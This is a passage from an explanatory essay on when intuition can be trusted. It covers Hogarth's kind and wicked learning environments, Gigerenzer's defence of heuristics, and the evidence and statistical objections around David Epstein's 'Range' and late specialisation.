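Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to the earlier expectation. Suppose someone expected 5 out of 10, has the correct impression of having scored 2, and weights the two equally because such impressions are often wrong. The estimate will be 3.5, which is 1.5 too high, but vanity does not cause the error. After an unexpectedly easy quiz, the same reasoning makes the estimate too low.

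Moore and Healy found that another form of overconfidence is harder to explain away. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time. Some ways of asking reduce this excessive precision, but none reversed it in the studies Moore and Healy reviewed. Gigerenzer's objection considerably weakens the evidence from two-choice quizzes, but it does not show that people are generally well calibrated.

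### Unrepresentative tests and unrepresentative experience

Overconfidence also appears where nobody selects the questions. Brenner and colleagues give the examples of physicians predicting pneumonia and economists forecasting recessions. Selection does not easily explain these cases, but the 1991 theory allows for them. Gigerenzer and colleagues name two possible causes of overconfidence, which can occur together: the questions may be an unrepresentative sample of the environment, or people may have learned the wrong validities for their cues. They add that people who have seen a skewed sample of cases will probably learn less accurate validities than people who have seen a representative one.

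Hogarth's wicked environments supply such skewed samples. The personnel manager with the worthless test saw 80 of 100 high scorers succeed, and so learned to be 80% confident in a high scorer. If he moves to a firm with similar applicants but no mentors, only about 50% of the high scorers will succeed. Even if a researcher tested him there on a random sample of high scorers, he would be overconfident by 30 points, because he learned from an unrepresentative sample at his old firm.

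The typhoid physician is a harder case. If a researcher picked patients from his ward at random and let him examine them as usual, his predictions would come true and his calibration would look excellent. A representative sample of questions can't expose a false belief when the person who holds it causes the outcomes. The researcher would have to stop him from touching the patients, which would make the test less like his normal practice.

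The premise that people learn roughly correct validities from experience is therefore safest in kind environments. The Konstanz students seem to have learned about German cities in such an environment, since football results and licence plates don't depend on anybody's guesses about population. Their good calibration is evidence about people who learn that way, but little evidence about employers or lenders, whose decisions determine which outcomes they see.

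People also can't rely on their confidence to warn them that they have reached an exception. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several subjects. More confident answers were more likely to be correct on questions that most people got right, but more likely to be wrong on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concludes that people judge their own answers by a simple rule that suits the environment in which they learned, and keep using it where it misleads them. This supports Gigerenzer's view of where confidence comes from, but also shows a weakness in his method. A representative sample contains mostly questions that people get right, so it can make them seem better at recognising their own mistakes than they are.

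### When a simple rule predicts better

Gigerenzer also defends the accuracy of intuition. He argues that much of it works by heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, and that ignoring information can improve predictions, depending on the environment. The view that a rule of judgment is good or bad only relative to its environment is called ecological rationality.

The statistical reason is that a prediction can go wrong in several ways:

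expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because a rule is too simple or has the wrong form. Variance is how much fitting the rule to a different sample would change its predictions. Noise is the error that no rule can predict. A complex model can follow the data closely, so it tends to have low bias, but in a small sample much of what it fits is chance, which gives it high variance.

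Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, a complex model has no bias and a variance of 20, and the noise is 10. The simple rule's expected error is 23 (3² + 4 + 10) and the complex model's is 30. With ten times as much data, the variances might fall to 0.4 and 2. The simple rule's error would then be 19.4 and the complex model's 12, because more data doesn't reduce the simple rule's bias.

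One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples compares two methods of predicting which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate. *Gerd Gigerenzer’s Gut Feelings* (Collins, 2018), a review of one of his popular books, gives the figures. One method was a regression that combined 18 variables. The other was Take the Best, a rule that works much like the student's search through her cues for city size. It compares the schools on the single best predictor, such as attendance, and uses the next only if they tie. The researchers fitted both methods to half of 57 schools and tested them on the other half. On the schools used for fitting, the regression was right 72% of the time and Take the Best 65%. On the new schools, the regression fell to 54%, barely better than a coin toss, and Take the Best fell to 60%.

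Collins is not surprised that a regression with 18 variables did badly on fewer than 30 schools. That contest was one of 20, and across them all Take the Best beat regression by 71% to 68% on new cases. Only three of the 20 had more than 30 cases for fitting, and the researchers had reduced each predictor to two values, such as high or low. When they supplied the actual numbers, the two methods tied at 76%, which is still impressive for a rule that often uses only one predictor.

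But Take the Best won these contests when run by a computer, which worked out the order of the predictors from the data and applied the rule consistently. A person relying on a hunch has to have learned a good order from experience, pick a suitable rule for the occasion, and apply it the same way every time. Goldberg's clinicians did worse than formulas that imitated them because they were inconsistent. The success of simple rules shows that a good intuition can be simple, but it doesn't show that anybody's intuition follows a good rule.

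Collins describes two hospital studies with different results. In one, doctors were sending 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit. After researchers showed them which cues predicted heart attacks, their unaided decisions improved and stayed better. In the other, physicians compared their diagnoses with a computer's for 18 months and became almost as accurate as it was, but they soon slipped back to their old level when the researchers took the computer away. Good cues can improve judgment, but people may need continued feedback to keep using them well.

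### What Gigerenzer means by intuition

Part of the disagreement is about what "intuition" means. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the opening chapter of his book *The Intelligence of Intuition*, Gigerenzer (2023) defines an intuition as a feeling that is based on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness, and has an unconscious rationale. Hogarth's definition doesn't require long experience, so a student's snap answer to an unfamiliar puzzle can count as a bad intuition under his definition but isn't an intuition under Gigerenzer's.

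In the same chapter, Gigerenzer accuses many researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to find biases where there are none. Like Hertwig and colleagues, he objects that experiments on biases give people little chance to learn. *The rationality wars*, his 2024 account of the dispute, adds that bias researchers treated logical consistency as a universal standard for decisions.

Gigerenzer prefers evidence from experts. Experimenters showed experienced handball players short videos of top games, froze the picture, and asked what they would do next. The players answered immediately, then again after studying the picture. Some changed their minds, but their first choice was usually better than their later one. Experienced golfers also putted better when they had to hurry, while novices did better with more time. These results fit Hogarth's account well, because handball players and golfers see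 immediately whether the ball went in.

Gigerenzer agrees with Hogarth, Kahneman and Klein that good intuitions require feedback and don't carry over from one field to another. He continues to connect intuition with explicit rules. He and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos call simple heuristics "analytical models of intuition" in the title of their 2025 editorial.

Gigerenzer's definition of intuition still covers the typhoid physician, who had years of experience and a quick feeling about each patient that he probably couldn't have explained. Gigerenzer could exclude him by requiring the experience to be representative as well as long. Intuitions would then be trustworthy almost by definition, but a person with a strong hunch would need something like Hogarth's test to tell whether it was an intuition.

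## What David Epstein's "Range" made of the idea

Hogarth's test is for someone who has a hunch and wants to know whether to trust it. In his bestseller *Range: Why Generalists Triumph in a Specialized World* (2019), the journalist David Epstein uses Hogarth's two terms to answer a different question, whether people should specialise early. He argues that in most fields they should not.

The book opens with two athletes. Tiger Woods played golf and little else from the age of two. Roger Federer tried skiing, basketball and soccer before settling on tennis, by which time he was well behind other teenagers, as Jim Holt recounts in his New York Times review, *Remember the ‘10,000 Hours’ Rule for Success?* (2019). Epstein thinks people have drawn too much from stories like those of Woods and the Polgár sisters, whose father trained them from early childhood to become chess champions.

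Epstein accepts that early training works in chess. Strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they learn over years of practice. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon asked players to reproduce positions from memory, and the experts lost their advantage when the pieces were arranged in ways that would never occur in a game. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli later found that competitive players who began rigorous training by the age of twelve had about a one in four chance of becoming international masters, the level below grandmaster, compared with one in 55 for those who began later. Some of that gap may exist because keen and talented children start sooner.

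Epstein calls golf and chess kind because their patterns repeat and their feedback is accurate and usually fast. In wicked fields, the rules may be unclear, patterns may be absent or hard to see, and feedback is often late, inaccurate or both. He argues in GBH's *The advantage of being a generalist* (2019) that golf and chess are the exceptions, and that much of the world is closer to what Hogarth called "Martian tennis". In that game, people are playing something with rackets, but nobody has explained the rules, which can change without notice.

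### From a judgment to a whole field

Epstein's definition combines Hogarth's condition, accurate feedback, with Kahneman and Klein's, regularity. The typhoid physician's case shows why it helps to separate the two, since the outcomes on his ward were regular but the feedback misled him. The word "inaccurate" in Epstein's definition could describe that feedback, but a reader who has learned to look for unclear rules and slow results would probably overlook the problem.

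Epstein also changed what the terms describe. In an interview for an American Express podcast, he presents kind and wicked as the ends of a spectrum of activities. Hogarth and colleagues apply them to the match between the setting where a person learned something and the setting where they use it, so a single field can contain both kinds of environment. In golf, for example, a player sees at once where a putt went. But a player who has a good season after changing coaches can't see how they would have done with the old coach, and may credit the new one with what was only luck.

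Hogarth used occupations as examples, which encouraged the shorthand of calling a whole occupation kind or wicked. The shorthand is convenient for choosing a career but much less useful for deciding whether to believe a professional, because expertise is usually fractionated, meaning that a professional may have reliable intuition for some tasks in the job and not for others.

Epstein makes a similar distinction for machines. He expects them to do best in narrow, stable worlds and people to keep the advantage in open-ended ones. He describes a "freestyle" chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat a chess supercomputer and grandmasters who had computers of their own, because the amateurs were better at directing the machines. The example doesn't support his distinction very well, because chess is a narrow, stable world and people still added something there.

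### Does breadth help where feedback is poor?

Epstein needs more than Hogarth's account of wicked environments to argue for specialising late. He also needs the premise that broad experience improves judgment where feedback is missing or misleading.

Broader training would not have helped the typhoid physician. Even if he had also trained as a surgeon and a chemist, he would still have felt his patients' tongues and watched them fall ill.

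Varied experience exposes a mistake only when it happens to change the conditions that hid it, so breadth helps the personnel manager with the worthless test only a little. If he moves to a firm without mentors, his high scorers will do worse, and he may start to suspect that something at the old firm was helping them. But if the new firm also turns away low scorers, he still can't discover that they would have done just as well.

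Epstein's main psychological evidence is a finding he summarises as "breadth of training predicts breadth of transfer". People who learn something in many contexts rely less on any one example and are better at applying what they know to a new situation. This is relevant to one kind of wicked environment, in which people have to use what they learned in a different setting. The finding doesn't show what happens when the feedback is bad in all those contexts, and the learner might then acquire a more general mistake.

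He also cites a study in which experienced accountants did worse than novices at applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Old habits evidently got in the way, but the novices only had less experience, not the broader experience of generalists.

The economist Ofer Malamud's comparison of British graduates has a better design because it uses a difference between school systems that the students didn't choose. Students in England and Wales had to specialise before university, while those in Scotland had to study several fields during their first two years at university. The Scots earned less at first but soon caught up, and the English and Welsh graduates were more likely to leave their field. Malamud concluded that the Scots' better choice of field outweighed their loss of specific skills. This is good evidence for trying things out before committing. But the same argument would apply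 to a child choosing between golf and chess, so it doesn't show that breadth makes up for bad feedback.

### What the top performers did as children

Sport has the most evidence on early specialisation. Arne Güllich, Brooke Macnamara and David Hambrick, in *What Makes a Champion?* (2021), combined 51 study reports on 6,096 athletes, including 772 of the world's best. Early practice in several sports, rather than early specialisation, predicted world-class performance.

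They then extended the comparison to other fields with Michael Barth. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets that include 34,839 top adult performers. It mostly compares the very best with people just below them, such as Nobel laureates with winners of national science awards. On average, world-class athletes had practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had. Among juniors, by contrast, the better athletes had specialised more.

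The review gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

| Field | More practice in other disciplines | Slower early progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Music | 0.39 | No data |
| Chess | No data | 0.56 |

These are moderate differences. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a d of 0.5 means a randomly chosen member of the higher group exceeds a randomly chosen member of the lower one about 64% of the time.

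Güllich and colleagues describe the pattern as highly consistent across fields, but the table has important gaps. The chess comparison covers 15 players who reached the world's top three and nine who peaked between fourth and tenth. The top-three players were rated 48 points higher than the others at their peak, but 62 points lower at age 14. These ratings don't show whether the top-three players had done anything besides chess.

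The music result comes from 911 operas by 59 famous composers. Operas tended to succeed more when the composer had already written more works across all genres, and less when he had written more in the same genre. This is weak evidence about whether a seven-year-old violinist should take up the flute. It also concerns composing, whereas Epstein counts classical performance among his kind environments.

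Studies of particular sports don't all agree. *The Association Between Early Sport Specialization and Injury and Career Outcomes*, a study of American football players, cites two others, of marathon running and soccer, in which earlier specialisers did better. Epstein uses soccer as an example of the reverse, because most of the German team that won the 2014 World Cup specialised late. A 2026 review, *Early sport specialization and youth athlete health*, concludes that research has not shown a general advantage for specialising early or proved that specialising late is better.

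### The trouble with studying only the best

Critics soon raised a statistical objection to the *Science* review. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asks whether the researchers were "conditioning on a collider", and points out that short players do pretty well in the NBA. A collider is something that several causes affect, such as reaching the top of a sport. Among people who have reached it, those who lacked one advantage probably had more of another. A short man needs exceptional skill to play in the NBA at all, and that skill can make up for his height. Similarly, an athlete who reached national level with little early practice in the sport may have been unusually talented, and that talent may have helped them advance further.

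Michel Nivard applies the objection to early success in remarks that appear in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post. He argues that early and adult performance go together in the population as a whole, and that looking only at elite performers reverses the relation. A sport with 1,000 young athletes can illustrate this, again with invented numbers:

| | Become world-class | Become national-class | Reach neither level | Total |
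|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stars | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 18 | 72 | 810 | 900 |

Early stars make up 36% of the world-class athletes (10 of 28) and 45% of the national-class ones (60 of 132). A researcher who studied only those two groups would find that the better adults were less likely to have been early stars. Yet 10% of early stars become world-class, compared with 2% of everyone else. The researcher's comparison leaves out the 840 athletes who reached neither level, few of whom were early stars.

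The review's own figures show that early success strongly predicts later success. Its best-known finding is that nearly 90% of international junior athletes and international senior athletes are different people. Güllich and colleagues estimate that only 13% of the athletes in the two groups combined belonged to both. About 18% of the juniors went on to compete internationally as seniors, and about 28% of the seniors had competed internationally as juniors. But the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times as high for international juniors as for other athletes. Most senior internationals come from outside the junior elite because more than 99% of young athletes are outside it.

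Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this and answer two other statistical objections. One is restriction of range, which weakens a correlation when everyone in the sample is similar. The other is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. They argue that neither would produce a negative relation between early and peak performance, or make the same kind of practice predict success in juniors and the opposite in adults. This is a reasonable reply about restriction of range, but it doesn't answer Nivard's point, because choosing whom to compare can reverse a relation as well as weaken it. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports such reversals in simulations, with supporting data from tracking chess players and athletes over time. The results depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined "elite".

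This undercuts the review's advice that youth coaches should replace some practice in the main discipline with practice in others, though it doesn't prove that breadth is useless. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* gives parents a more careful reading: late developers are common at the top, but a negative correlation among elites doesn't show that early success or specialisation harms anyone. To test that, researchers would have to follow children from the start, including those who quit.

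One study in the review partly avoids the problem by comparing different periods of the same careers. Liu and colleagues looked at more than 26,000 scientists, film directors and artists, and found that "hot streaks" of unusually successful work typically followed several years of work in other subjects or styles. The study included only people with long careers, so it may have missed people whose exploring didn't lead to success.

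### Whether feedback explains the pattern

Even if the results for top performers are sound, they don't fit Epstein's use of Hogarth. If breadth helps because feedback is poor, it should help scientists and do little for athletes, who can see whether they won. But the difference between 0.51 for sport and 0.58 for science is not statistically significant, and Güllich and colleagues report the same pattern in all types of Olympic sport. *Range and expert performance* describes Epstein as treating sport in general as kind. Tennis may be less repetitive than golf, but it still gave Federer clear feedback, because he always knew whether the ball was in.

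The review offers three possible explanations: people who try several disciplines may find one that suits them better, become more adaptable learners, or run less risk of injury and burnout. All three could apply even where feedback is perfect. If selection produced the pattern instead, the pattern isn't evidence about feedback. Epstein's advice to sample widely may well be good, particularly for someone who doesn't yet know what they like, but the case for it doesn't depend on whether a field is kind or wicked.

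Emre Soyer and Hogarth wrote their own popular book, *The Myth of Experience* (2020). Its subtitle, about why people draw wrong lessons and how they can correct them, keeps to Hogarth's original concern with what a particular experience has taught someone. *The Bajillion Dollar Question*, a Wardroom Podcast episode with Epstein as guest, includes the book in a reading list as the more popular treatment of *Educating Intuition*.

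Epstein has since moved closer to that concern. He titled a later newsletter post "Making a Wicked Learning Environment More Kind", and in its subtitle he advises building feedback where it isn't automatic.
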